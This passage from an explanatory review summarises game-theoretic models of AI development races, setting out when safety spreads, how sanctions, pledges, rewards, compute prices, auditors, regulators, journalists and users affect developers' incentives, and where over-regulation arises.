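| 20% | 51 | 2 | 121 | 61 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 50% | 51 | 2 | 76 | 38 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 70% | 51 | 2 | 45 | 23 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 90% | 51 | 2 | 15 | 8 | Safe | Safe |

When the risk of a setback is below 33%, teams do better as a group if they are unsafe, and a rule that forced them to be safe would lower their payoffs. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, calls this over-regulation and warns that punishing every unsafe team can cause it. When the risk is above 78%, fear of a setback makes safety spread without regulation. The group needs regulation to reach the outcome that is better for it only when the risk is between 33% and 78%.

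That middle region contains two different problems, divided at a risk of 1 − 1/(2s), or 67% here. At a risk of 50%, the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma, so unsafe work would return as soon as a regulator stopped enforcing safety. At 70%, a team facing a safe rival earns more if it is safe too. Safe teams therefore stay ahead once they make up more than about 79% of the population, and a regulator who got them past that point could largely step back. At 90%, safe teams pull ahead once they make up only about 14% of the population.

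Larger races need regulation over a wider range of risks. With N teams in each race, the first boundary doesn't move, but the second becomes

1 − 1/[Ns(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)].

With five teams and s = 1.5, safety spreads by itself only when the risk is above 94%. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and that team takes the whole prize.

### Why conditional safety works only in long races

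In a short race, a conditionally safe team copies an unsafe rival too late to catch up. The rival advances 1.5 steps in the first round, while the conditionally safe team advances one. They then move at the same speed, so the unsafe team finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Conditional safety therefore has the same boundaries as unconditional safety. Catching unsafe teams also makes little difference, because they lose one round's income but none of the prize.

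If the race instead takes a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and nearly all earnings come from income during the race. Suppose nobody catches unsafe teams and the setback risk is 55%. Two safe teams earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe teams earn 0.9 each. An unsafe team earns 1.08 against a rival that is always safe, so it has a reason to stay unsafe. Against a conditionally safe rival, it gains an advantage only in the first round and then earns 0.9, less than the 1 it would earn by being safe.

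The next table gives the boundaries for a long race with the same income, safety cost and speeds.

| Chance of being caught per round | Safety is better above | Always safe spreads above | Conditional safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 64% | 25% |
| 25% | 47% | 40% | 23% |
| 50% | 33% | Any risk | 17% |

In several of these cases, safe behaviour spreads even though the teams would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators may need to encourage risk-taking in long races, for example by monitoring less.

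Part of this result comes from a questionable payoff formula. Han and colleagues say that a team's risk grows with the share of rounds in which it works unsafely. Yet their formula gives a conditionally safe team no setback risk, even when it copies an unsafe rival for almost the whole race. The copying team finishes second, so the omission would make sense if only winners could suffer a setback, as in a later description of the model. If the risk applied to both teams, the last column of the table would equal the second in every row. Conditional safety would then spread exactly when it was better for the group. Excessive caution would remain only where monitoring helps teams that are always safe. The calculation does not include any benefit from protecting users from unsafe products.

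The result also depends on which strategies are available. Fernández Domingos and Han add a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies its rival. Two teams using it never become safe, because each keeps copying the other's unsafe move. In their model of races lasting about nine rounds, this strategy dominates at a maximum setback risk of 60%, and conditional safety dominates at 90%. Both results agree with the boundaries for a short race.

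Whether a race is "short" or "long" depends on how the prize per round compares with the income per round, not on calendar time. With an income of 4 per round and a prize of 10,000, the two are equal when the race takes 2,500 rounds. Han suggested in 2023 that AI able to do everything humans do would probably take very long to build, which would make the race long. But a race for an enormous prize can count as short even if it lasts for decades. *To Regulate or Not*, the journal version of the 2019 paper, also warns that believing there is a race can create one.

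### When some developers have more connections

In the models so far, any team could meet any other, but real companies compete in different numbers of markets and watch different rivals. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) places the teams on networks, where each team races against its neighbours and copies only them. The model leaves out conditional safety and sets β at 1, so a team almost always copies a neighbour that earns clearly more.

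| Network | Teams | Connections per team |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected | 100 | 99 |
| Square grid | 1,024 | 4 |
| Scale-free | 1,000 | 4 on average, with a few highly connected hubs |

The researchers used two kinds of scale-free network. In one kind, a team's neighbours are more often connected to each other. They generated ten networks of each kind and ran every simulation 25 times on each network.

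The grid made almost no difference, even with eight neighbours per team instead of four. On scale-free networks, safe development survived in short races over a much wider range of risks, especially where neighbours were closely connected. The range in which the group needs regulation shrank but did not disappear. In long races, teams on these networks took more risks, usually where this was better for them but sometimes where safety would have been better.

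A likely reason is that neighbours copy hubs. In a short race with a 50% setback risk, an unsafe hub with 40 neighbours earns about 3,000 per round while its neighbours are safe, but only about 1,500 once they have copied it. A safe hub earns about 2,000 per round once its neighbours have become safe too, so it has more influence in the long run than an unsafe one.

This effect depends on hubs earning more because they take part in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's payoff by its number of connections, the results were close to those on the grid.

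They also made the best-connected teams, the hubs, permanently safe. In a short race at a 50% risk, this sharply reduced unsafe work among the remaining teams, and making less connected teams safe after that added little. When every team was connected to every other, making 10% of them permanently safe had very little effect. In a long race, one permanently safe team in the largest hub was enough to make the whole population safe in most runs. This happened even at a 10% risk, where the teams would have earned more by working unsafely.

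Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could concentrate on a few influential developers. In their model, every connection is a separate race with its own full prize, so a hub with 40 neighbours can win 40 prizes. The suggestion is therefore plausible for companies that compete in many markets. But laboratories racing to build one transformative technology compete for a single prize, which is closer to the race with N teams. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can be sure what the real network of AI developers looks like.

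### Who bears the harm

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on societies of humans and machines, defends the focus on private risk. It argues that many of the most severe dangers of advanced AI may first harm developers and their immediate users, whereas climate change harms everyone together. But that harm can still spread to other people.

Han and colleagues test a version in which a setback also destroys some or all of a safe rival's earnings. They find that the boundaries for a short race stay the same, and take this as evidence that their results are robust. But a safe team that has lost a short race has almost no earnings to destroy. Both this version and the measure of what is better for the group, the teams' average payoff, still leave out people who aren't in the race.

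Suppose each setback costs outsiders h times as much as it costs the developer. Including that harm lowers the first boundary to

(1 − 1/s)/(1 + h).

| Harm to outsiders, compared with the developer's loss | Speed is better for everyone together below |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| The same | 17% |
| 9 times | 3.3% |
| 99 times | 0.3% |

The second boundary stays at 78%, because the developers still ignore this harm when they decide whom to copy. In the third row, regulation would therefore help between 3.3% and 78%, instead of between 33% and 78%. Outsiders may also benefit from faster progress, which would raise the first boundary again. But for a technology that could cause a global catastrophe, the last row is probably closer to the truth.

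### How much speed is worth

The first boundary also depends on measuring payoffs per round. At s = 1.5, an unsafe team finishes in two thirds of the time a safe team takes, so its prize per round is 50% larger. This measure suits a company that starts another, similar race as soon as one ends.

If the prize can be won only once, finishing sooner matters much less. Suppose a safe race takes three years, an unsafe one takes two, and teams discount the future by 10% a year. The earlier prize is then worth only 10% more, and speed is better for the group only when the setback risk is below about 9%. If the teams don't discount the future, safety is better for the group at any risk, and it spreads by itself when the risk is above 67%, whatever the value of s. The danger of over-regulation in a short race is therefore much smaller for a technology that developers will invent only once.

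The speeds themselves are fixed, and they are the same for every team with a given strategy. In the 2013 model, a more capable team can afford some safety and still win. Here the smallest speed advantage always wins the whole prize, which produces an odd result:

| Speed of unsafe teams | Safety is better above | Safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% |

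The range of risk in which the group needs regulation is widest when skipping precautions hardly makes a team faster. Luck would change this, as it does in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. If the speed advantage were tiny but a safe team still won 40% of its races against unsafe rivals, safety would spread by itself above a risk of about 18%, compared with 67% without luck.

Speed and risk are also separate numbers in the model, but in practice both usually depend on which precautions a team skips. Skipping a slow test that finds few faults may save months and add little risk, while skipping a quick but important one saves little time and adds a lot of risk. A regulator who could tell these tests apart could require some precautions without requiring all of them.

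### Can developers learn by copying?

Copying works best when there are many races and everyone can see how they ended. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* describes hundreds of AI races, in fields from digital marketing to military hardware. Companies in these fields can watch a rival's unsafe product succeed or fail and adjust their own practices.

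Developers racing to build the first transformative AI have no such record. There are also far fewer than 100 leading laboratories, and each can study its rivals closely enough to plan ahead. The model's payoffs are more informative about this race than its copying process, because they show when a careful team would lose to a careless one. However, the payoffs still assume that one team takes nearly everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* notes that open and commercial AI models already exist side by side and serve different users. If developers earn most of their money by serving different users in this way, the race is closer to a long one, and a developer that responds to a rival's carelessness by being careless too has a better chance of keeping both of them safe.

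## Which sanctions, rewards, pledges and prices make developers safer?

A regulator who wants to punish unsafe work only where it does harm must know how risky a technology is and how much time developers save by skipping precautions. In Han and colleagues' short races, for example, if the risk of a setback is 20%, speed benefits developers as a group when unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, but harms the group when unsafe teams are only 1.1 times as fast. Regulators can learn these figures only once a technology is widespread, and by then it is often too late to change its course, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

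### Slowing down unsafe rivals

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) adds sanctions and rewards to the race between pairs of safe and unsafe teams. A safe team that sees its rival work unsafely can slow the rival down from the next round on, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. This takes effort, so the safe team slows down too. Losing speed puts the prize at risk, which losing one round's income would not do.

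Suppose a sanction costs both teams the same amount of speed, a. The unsafe team still wins the prize, but it takes longer, so it earns less per round. If the race has many steps and the prize is large, punishers do better than unsafe teams when both are equally common if the setback risk is above about

1 − 1/(3s − 2a),

where s is the speed of an unsafe team and safe teams have a speed of 1. The table uses s = 1.5.

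| Speed that each side loses | Punishers spread above a risk of |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 33% |

In the last row, neither team can ever finish when a punisher meets an unsafe rival. Punishers still spread, because they race each other at full speed while unsafe teams keep getting sanctioned. In most models of cooperation, by contrast, punishment helps only if it harms the punisher much less than the target.

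Sanctions between rivals can lapse, though, because a safe team that never punishes does just as well as a punisher when nobody is unsafe. Such teams can slowly replace the punishers by chance, and unsafe teams then return.

### When sanctions work too well

If a sanction slows the punisher by 0.3 and the unsafe team by 1, their speeds fall to 0.7 and 0.5, so the punisher wins the race and the whole prize. Punishing then benefits the punisher at any level of risk, even where the group would be better off with fast development.

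At a risk of 20%, where speed is better for the group, the population is unsafe almost all the time without sanctions. These sanctions reduce that to about 1% of the time, but the teams lose about a sixth of their earnings. Han and colleagues class this as over-regulation, although the teams do the punishing themselves, without a regulator.

### Helping safe rivals

A team can also reward a safe rival by speeding it up, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff, at some cost to its own speed. Two rewarding teams help each other. They do better than unsafe teams, when both are equally common, if the risk is above

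1 − (1 + gain − cost)/(3s).

If a reward raises the rival's speed by 1 and lowers the giver's by 0.3, the threshold falls from 78% to 62%. If the giver loses as much speed as the rival gains, the reward achieves nothing, but a sanction that slows both developers equally still helps.

Rewarding teams always lose to ordinary safe teams, which accept their help, give none back and take the whole prize. Rewarding teams therefore stay rare, but they can move a population out of unsafe development before ordinary safe teams replace them. At low risk, unsafe teams then replace the ordinary safe teams, so rewards cause no over-regulation in the model. A government could still cause over-regulation by paying a large, permanent bonus for safe work, because the bonus would not disappear as the rewarding teams do.

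Rewards reduce unsafe work more than sanctions do only when they slow the giver a lot but greatly speed up the recipient. In one example, a reward adds 3 to a rival's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's. Two teams that reward each other then move at 2.5 times their normal speed, which is a lot to expect from sharing staff and knowledge. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown, and sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

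### Punishing only broken pledges

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose a rule that doesn't require a regulator to know the risk. Before a race, two teams can pledge to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both agree. A team that pledges and then works unsafely is liable to sanctions, while a team that refuses to pledge can work unsafely without any penalty. The teams can follow five strategies:

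- Honest pledgers work safely if their rival pledges too, and unsafely otherwise.
- Enforcers do the same, and also slow down a rival that breaks its pledge.
- Cheats pledge and then work unsafely.
- Open risk-takers refuse to pledge and work unsafely.
- Unpledged safe teams refuse to pledge but always work safely.

A team has a reason to pledge because honest pledgers and enforcers don't hold back against a rival that refuses. For a short race with a prize B and W steps, leaving out the small income along the way:

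1. If a team refuses, its rival works unsafely too. Both finish together, and each earns (1 − p)sB/(2W) per round, where p is the setback risk.
2. If both pledge and keep their word, each earns B/(2W).
3. Pledging therefore pays if (1 − p)s is below 1, or in other words if p is above 1 − 1/s.

This is exactly the boundary above which safety is better for the group (33% at s = 1.5). Teams that copy whatever earns more end up pledging only where safety is worthwhile for them.

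The table shows the percentage of time the population spends with unsafe strategies in the long run. The percentages come from the formulas in the two papers, with s = 1.5, sanctions that take 0.3 from the punisher and 1 from the target, a strong tendency to copy strategies with higher payoffs (β = 1), and pledges that are free to make.

| Setback risk | Better for the group | No sanctions | All unsafe work punished | Only broken pledges punished |
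|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Unsafe | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| 50% | Safe | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| 90% | Safe | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pledges work less well when sanctions are costly. Suppose a sanction lowers both sides' payoffs by 1 and the risk is 60%. When teams punish all unsafe work, the population is unsafe nearly all the time. With free pledges, it is still unsafe about two thirds of the time, and most of the unsafe teams are cheats, which pledge to be safe and then break the pledge. A small charge for pledging would help, because cheats would then tend to stop pledging and could no longer exploit honest teams.

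Han and colleagues find a similar pattern when an outside institution punishes teams. If the institution slows every unsafe team by 1, unsafe work disappears even when risk is low. A sanction of 0.5 causes less over-regulation but also helps less where the group needs safety. Punishing only teams that break their pledges again avoids most of the over-regulation.

### How many cheats must a regulator catch?

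The pledge model assumes that a breach is visible after one round. It does not vary the chance of detection, but the payoffs show what would happen if some cheats escaped. Among honest pledgers, a cheat that nobody catches wins the whole prize. If q is the chance of catching it in time to stop it winning, cheating pays when

2s(1 − q)(1 − p) > 1.

At s = 1.5 and a 50% setback risk, enforcement has to stop at least a third of cheats. If the risk is just above the 33% boundary, enforcement has to stop half of them. If the risk is above 67%, a team facing an honest pledger prefers to be safe even without enforcement.

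These rates are modest, but the timing of the sanction matters. Suppose the race has 100 steps, an honest developer completes one step per round, and a regulator slows a cheat from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5. If the regulator acts after 50 rounds, the cheat has completed 75 steps and its honest rival 50, so both need another 50 rounds and they tie. If the regulator acts any later, the cheat wins. A steady 1.4% chance of detection per round would catch half of all cheats by round 50. A regulator that learns about missing precautions only after a system's release would catch none in time.

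If nobody punishes a broken pledge, cheats can exploit honest teams wherever the risk is below 67%. Some voluntary agreements, such as the White House Accord, have no such penalties. Han and colleagues argue that ordinary contracts could enforce pledges without the extensive legal arrangements that a windfall clause would need, but they expect that a worldwide race would require an international institution.

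The model covers races between two teams. The same reasoning works with more teams if the pledge takes effect only when everyone signs, because a refusal then releases all the others. But a single developer could then block the agreement. If the pledge instead binds those who sign even if others refuse, a developer that refuses can outrun them without breaking any promise.

### If the disaster harms everyone

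In these models, a setback wipes out only the earnings of the team that took the risk. Pledges could also work if a disaster would ruin both competitors. If two unsafe teams each had an independent probability p of causing such a disaster, both would keep their earnings with probability (1 − p)². At s = 1.5, pledging would then be worthwhile once p was above about 18%, which is also the level above which safety is better for the pair.

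Developers don't consider harm to others when they decide whether to pledge. If a setback harms outsiders nine times as much as it harms the developer, speed does more harm than good once the risk exceeds about 3%, but developers refuse to pledge until the risk reaches 33%. At a risk of 20%, punishing all unsafe work would produce the better result in the table, while the pledge system would leave the population unsafe 99% of the time. The case for letting developers opt out is therefore weak when a technology could cause a global catastrophe.

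Sanctions that slow a developer have one advantage over the liability that Tan considers, because they take effect during the race and don't depend on anyone surviving a disaster to pay. But they require an authority that can find and slow every serious competitor, including those abroad. Jensen and colleagues note that governments may regulate too little to keep their own developers ahead. A regulator may also shirk its duties, a possibility these models leave out.

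### Minimum standards and fines

A weak legal minimum can make a technology less safe than no minimum at all. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two developers who share profits, one that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it. In one example, the finished product has a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the law requires the second developer to reach a minimum somewhat below 0.5, the first can cut its safety spending and leave the second to make up the difference. The product then only just meets the minimum.

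Well-chosen legal minimums can instead make the product safer and leave both developers better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Developers would then have a reason to ask for regulation. As with pledges, the benefit comes from making a promise binding, but developers can't opt out of a legal minimum.

Customers can also reward safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that use an AI model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so they pay more for a safer one. The higher price reflects only the costs that these companies expect to bear themselves. Audits and fines lead the provider to invest more in safety, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, at the public's expense.

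### Does cheaper computing power make AI safer?

The price of computing power also affects how much developers invest in safety. A chip maker or cloud provider with market power can change this price, and a government can do so through taxes and subsidies. Jensen and colleagues model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety.

A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets 1 and the others get 0, but a disaster replaces these payoffs with a loss for every developer. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster. Safety is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance.

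Three numbers determine the effect of the price:

- α is the percentage by which the safety odds rise when a developer uses 1% more computing power for safety.
- β is the percentage by which performance rises when it uses 1% more for performance.
- θ is the percentage by which the safety odds fall when performance rises by 1%.

If a developer uses 1% more computing power for both safety and performance, its safety odds change by about α − θβ percent. When θ is above α/β, performance creates danger faster than safety work removes it. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, a higher price makes the race safer in this case, while a lower price makes it safer when θ is below α/β.

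The table applies the model to two identical developers with α = β = 0.5. Each loses half the value of the prize if a disaster happens, and at the original price the chance of a disaster is 19% in every row. The last column adds a discount only on computing power used for safety, a case the original paper does not analyse.

| θ | All computing at half price | All computing at a tenth of the price | Half price for safety work only |
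|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 9% | 15% |
| 1 | 19% | 19% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 23% | 17% |

A general discount on chips lowers the risk in the first row and raises it in the last. A discount for safety work lowers the risk in every row, but a seller would have to know how customers used their chips. A developer could easily label capability research as safety research, since many experiments serve both purposes.

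Nobody has measured θ for the most dangerous systems. θ may be low, or even negative, for products like self-driving cars, which customers won't buy unless they are both capable and safe. Jensen and colleagues also cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve with size in similar ways, but this is weak evidence about the risk of losing control of much more capable systems. If θ is high for those systems, the race will become more dangerous as computing power gets cheaper, even if no policy changes.

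### Whom to subsidise

A seller or government can also offer a discount to one developer. If the discount is large enough, rivals can hardly compete, so the favoured developer can make its system very safe. Jensen and colleagues find that the chance of a disaster then approaches zero, provided the favoured developer has no other reason to hurry, such as wanting to enjoy the technology sooner. A smaller discount can raise the risk unless θ is fairly low.

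If one developer is better at turning computing power into performance, a moderate discount for that developer tends to be safer than the same discount for its rival when θ is high, because it widens the lead and reduces the pressure to neglect safety. When θ is very high, giving no discount is safer still. When θ is low and every developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker developer is better, because it has less need to neglect safety when the gap is smaller.

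Helping the more cautious developer can also backfire. Suppose one developer expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival expects to lose. A discount for the cautious developer may lead the reckless one to cut corners to keep up. A discount for the reckless developer relieves that pressure, and the cautious one gives up less safety in response than the reckless one would. Supporting the reckless developer is therefore safer in many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues calculate. If the cautious developer is instead the one that believes safety is hard to achieve, supporting it is reliably better only if the two disagree strongly and only the winner can cause a disaster.

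Jensen and colleagues checked these findings by computer for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them. Unlike the models of sanctions and pledges, theirs includes a disaster that harms every developer, and they judge policies by the chance of avoiding it. This makes their model more informative about a shared catastrophe, although its developers still ignore harm to the public when they decide how much safety to buy.

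Raising the price for everyone is difficult in practice. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, consider taxes on specific AI activities, which could also help pay for regulators. They warn that these activities are hard to measure and that taxes can slow innovation. If foreign developers escape a tax on computing power, they gain a price advantage over domestic ones. The tax may then narrow a domestic developer's lead and increase the pressure on that developer to cut corners.

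## What happens when regulators, users and the press have incentives of their own?

In most of the models of sanctions above, a developer that cuts corners faces a fixed penalty, or a fixed chance of one. But inspections cost money, which an inspector can save by skipping them. Since 2023, Han and colleagues have built models in which regulators, auditors, journalists and users also choose what to do, usually by copying strategies that earn higher payoffs.

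### Why a regulator might do nothing

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three populations. Users decide whether to adopt an AI product, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to inspect developers and fine the unsafe ones. Each encounter involves one user, one developer and one regulator.

The table gives the payoffs when the user adopts, using mostly the paper's values. Safety costs the developer 0.5 and the fine is 1.5. Inspecting costs the regulator 0.5, and imposing a fine costs it another 0.5. An unsafe product is worth 0.8 to the user if it is still mildly useful and −0.8 if it is harmful.

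| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does nothing | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 0.8 or −0.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does nothing | 0.8 or −0.8 | 4 | 4 |

The regulator receives a payoff of 4 whenever a user adopts AI, because the model assumes that its funding grows with the use of AI. It earns more by doing nothing, whatever the developer does. Developers then have no reason to make their products safe, and a larger fine has no effect because nobody imposes it. Users adopt the unsafe products if these are still mildly useful and reject them if they are harmful.

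### Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers

A government could pay regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. The reward has to exceed the combined cost of inspecting and fining, which is 1 in the example. Suppose the reward is 2 and every user adopts at first.

1. While most developers are unsafe, inspections earn more than they cost, so more regulators enforce.
2. Once more than a third of regulators enforce, the expected fine exceeds the cost of safety. Developers become safer.
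3. Once fewer than a third of developers are unsafe, inspections no longer pay for themselves. Regulators stop.
4. Without enforcement, unsafe work pays again, and the cycle restarts.

If unsafe products are mildly useful, users keep adopting throughout. If they are harmful, users start to leave when fewer than one in six developers is safe. Trust can recover if developers improve soon enough. But if adoption falls below a third, the rewards for inspecting don't cover its cost, even when every developer is unsafe. Enforcement then never resumes, and the three populations settle into a state with no adoption, no enforcement and no safety.

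The model's equations also imply that larger fines do little to make developers safer. When every user adopts, on average over a full cycle, a third of developers are unsafe and a third of regulators enforce. Doubling the fine halves average enforcement but leaves the share of unsafe developers at a third. To halve that share, the government has to raise the reward from 2 to 3.5.

### Users who look at the regulator's record

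Alalawi and colleagues also consider users who adopt only if the regulator has a good record. A regulator that does nothing then loses its funding. Even if every developer is already safe, the regulator earns 3.5 by enforcing and 0 by doing nothing, so the cycle stops at the third step. Widespread adoption, safety and enforcement can last if the regulator's funding exceeds the cost of enforcement and the fine exceeds the cost of safety.

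If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, the cost exceeds the funding of 4, and regulators have no reason to keep enforcing once developers are safe. Careful users can reduce adoption, because they turn down mildly useful products they would otherwise have used. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that governments build their own ability to evaluate AI systems and subsidise organisations that evaluate them well. Rewards and careful users also appear as remedies in the journal version of *Trust AI Regulation?* (2025).

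The second remedy depends heavily on how regulators are funded, because an agency with a fixed budget loses no money when users stay away. The model has many regulators that copy each other, which describes private certifiers better than a single national agency. It also leaves out users who adopt without checking the record while others check it, though skipping the check saves effort once nearly all regulators do their job.

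### Why a flat fee for auditors fails

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies private auditors that AI companies must hire. In the main example, a thorough auditor spends one unit more per company than a cheap one and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while the cheap one catches none. Companies can tell which kind of auditor they have and adjust their behaviour to it, but the government cannot tell the two apart.

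The table compares three ways for the government to pay auditors, using a payment of 2 per company. Each cell gives the thorough auditor's profit first and the cheap auditor's second.

| Companies' behaviour | Flat fee | Bounty for a catch | Fee reclaimed after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | 1, 2 | 0.2, 0 | −0.3, 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough auditor | 1, 2 | −1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Always safe | 1, 2 | −1, 0 | 1, 2 |

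A flat fee raises both profits equally, so the cheap auditor always stays ahead by 1.

A bounty for catching unsafe companies attracts thorough auditors while companies are careless. But companies soon learn to be safe whenever a thorough auditor is watching, so the auditor has nobody to catch. Auditors then stop investing in thorough audits, and unsafe work returns. A larger bounty does not help, because a thorough auditor still cannot collect it. Bova and colleagues compare this to the credit rating agencies that overlooked new risks before the financial crisis of 2007–8. They add that a bounty might tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent violations.

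They recommend paying every auditor and reclaiming the money if the auditor missed unsafe work. This makes being thorough the better choice in the second row. If cheap auditors catch nothing, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of thorough work. But in the last row, where companies are safe regardless of who audits them, cheap auditors earn more again, and standards can slip until unsafe work returns.

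A government that inspected companies itself and caught the same 60% would deter more unsafe work than private auditors do. It would also over-regulate more, because private auditors mostly stop investing where the risk is low. Bova and colleagues find that this advantage of private auditors matters little once the harm to outsiders is large.

To reclaim a fee, the government has to discover what the auditor missed, and Bova and colleagues accept that it would need a strong monitoring capacity of its own to do so. According to the 2024 journal version of *Both eyes open*, the benefits also weaken when there are about 10 AI companies instead of 50, and there are even fewer at the frontier of AI development.

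### Can journalists do the regulator's job?

In 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's contracts barred departing employees from criticising the company. OpenAI then removed the clauses. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) cite this case and ask whether reporting could keep AI products safe without a formal regulator.

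Users in the model can always adopt, never adopt, follow a free news outlet that guesses at random, or pay for one that investigates. A user gains 0.4 from adopting a safe product and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one, and the developer gains 0.4 from each adoption.

Reports must be accurate enough to be worth their price to users and to make unsafe developers lose more in sales than they save on safety. The next table gives the minimum accuracy for each condition, derived from the payoffs. The minimum for users assumes the mix of safe and unsafe developers that makes a report most useful. The minimum for developers assumes that every user follows the reports.

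| Cost | Accuracy needed if this is the price of a report | Accuracy needed if this is the extra cost of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 75% |

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues simulate reports that are 90% accurate and find that safety and adoption can persist with a report price of up to about 0.35 and a safety cost of up to about 0.25. The first figure looks too high, because with these payoffs, paying more than about 0.21 for a report is never a user's best choice. The simulations average behaviour over time, so they may include an early period before users gave up on the reports.

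Good reporting also reduces demand for itself. When many users follow it, developers become safe, so users stop paying for reports and adopt every AI system. Unsafe developers then exploit them, which makes reports valuable again.

Whether this cycle begins can depend on the starting point. In one example, the cycle begins if half of the developers are safe at first, but if only 45% are, the population ends up with no safe developers and no adoption. Of more than a million starting points tested, 38.6% led to this collapse. In simulations where users and developers occasionally tried a strategy at random, the population consistently escaped the collapse.

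The outlets in this model do not choose how hard to work. In Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), *Media and responsible AI governance*, they do. An outlet gains reputation from a correct recommendation and loses some from a wrong one. If everyone follows its advice, investigating pays when

chance that a guess is wrong × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong) > cost of investigating.

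If guesses are wrong half the time and the gain and loss are both 1, an outlet will spend up to 1 on an investigation. If only half of users follow its advice, it will spend up to 0.5.

Balabanova and colleagues compare reporting on developers with reporting on regulators. Accurate reports about developers can replace formal enforcement, because they show users which developers are unsafe. Accurate reports about regulators give users the record they need in Alalawi and colleagues' model. These reports also support enforcement, unless it is very expensive.

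However, the formula treats the chance of a wrong guess as fixed. If nearly every product were safe, an outlet could call them all safe without investigating and almost always be right. Investigative reporting would then decline for much the same reason that thorough auditing declines under a bounty.

### Users who check less as their trust grows

Users can also check AI systems themselves. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) define trust as checking less often. In their model, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds. Some users adopt the system every round without checking. Others check every round and stop adopting after an unsafe result. A third group starts the same way but checks only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds in a row.

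Suppose a safe product gives the user a payoff of 4 per round, and each check reduces that payoff by 0.5. With a safe developer, a user who never checks gets 4 per round, a user who has learned to trust gets about 3.8, and a user who always checks gets 3.5. Users therefore check less often as developers become safer.

A few vigilant users are enough to make developers choose safety. Suppose each adoption earns the developer 4, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty for unsafe work is 0.1. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from users who don't check, but only 0.39 from users who do, because those users adopt only once in ten rounds. A safe developer earns 3.5 from both. Safety is therefore more profitable once more than about 11% of users check, but each user would rather leave the checking to others.

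With this penalty, developers stay safe when the cost to users of checking them is low. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safety rises and falls in cycles. At a cost of 1, most users stop checking, developers exploit them, and adoption collapses. Simulated users and developers that learn by trial and error can sustain safety at somewhat higher costs, because their constant experimenting means some users keep checking.

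Bashir and colleagues recommend making checks easier through accessible audits, standard documentation and independent evaluations. They also find that a penalty larger than the cost of safety can keep developers acting safely even when every user adopts without checking. But they treat the penalty as fixed and certain, and in Alalawi and colleagues' model the regulator may have no reason to impose it.

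### What would it take to add a race?

Most of these models leave out the prize for being first. A developer's payoff depends on whether it complies and whether users adopt its product, but not on how fast its rivals are. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully capture the race between AI companies. We can therefore learn more from the results about whether developers will follow a safety rule than about how fast they will go. The auditing model by Bova and colleagues is an exception, because it builds on the race between safe and unsafe teams and keeps both the prize and the speed advantage. But it has no users, and its government reliably pays auditors and reclaims fees.

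A prize could easily outweigh the penalties. In the first example of this section, a developer saves 0.5 by being unsafe and risks a fine of 1.5. Suppose unsafe work also raises its chance of winning a prize worth 10 by ten percentage points. The total gain from unsafe work is then 1.5, the same as the fine, so even a developer certain to be fined is barely deterred. A sanction that slows the developer down, as in the earlier models, would work better.

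Users would also lose influence. They discipline developers by refusing to buy, but a developer racing for a military or scientific lead can benefit from a system it never sells. In the models with users, people avoid the harm from unsafe AI by not adopting it, but nobody could avoid a global disaster that way.

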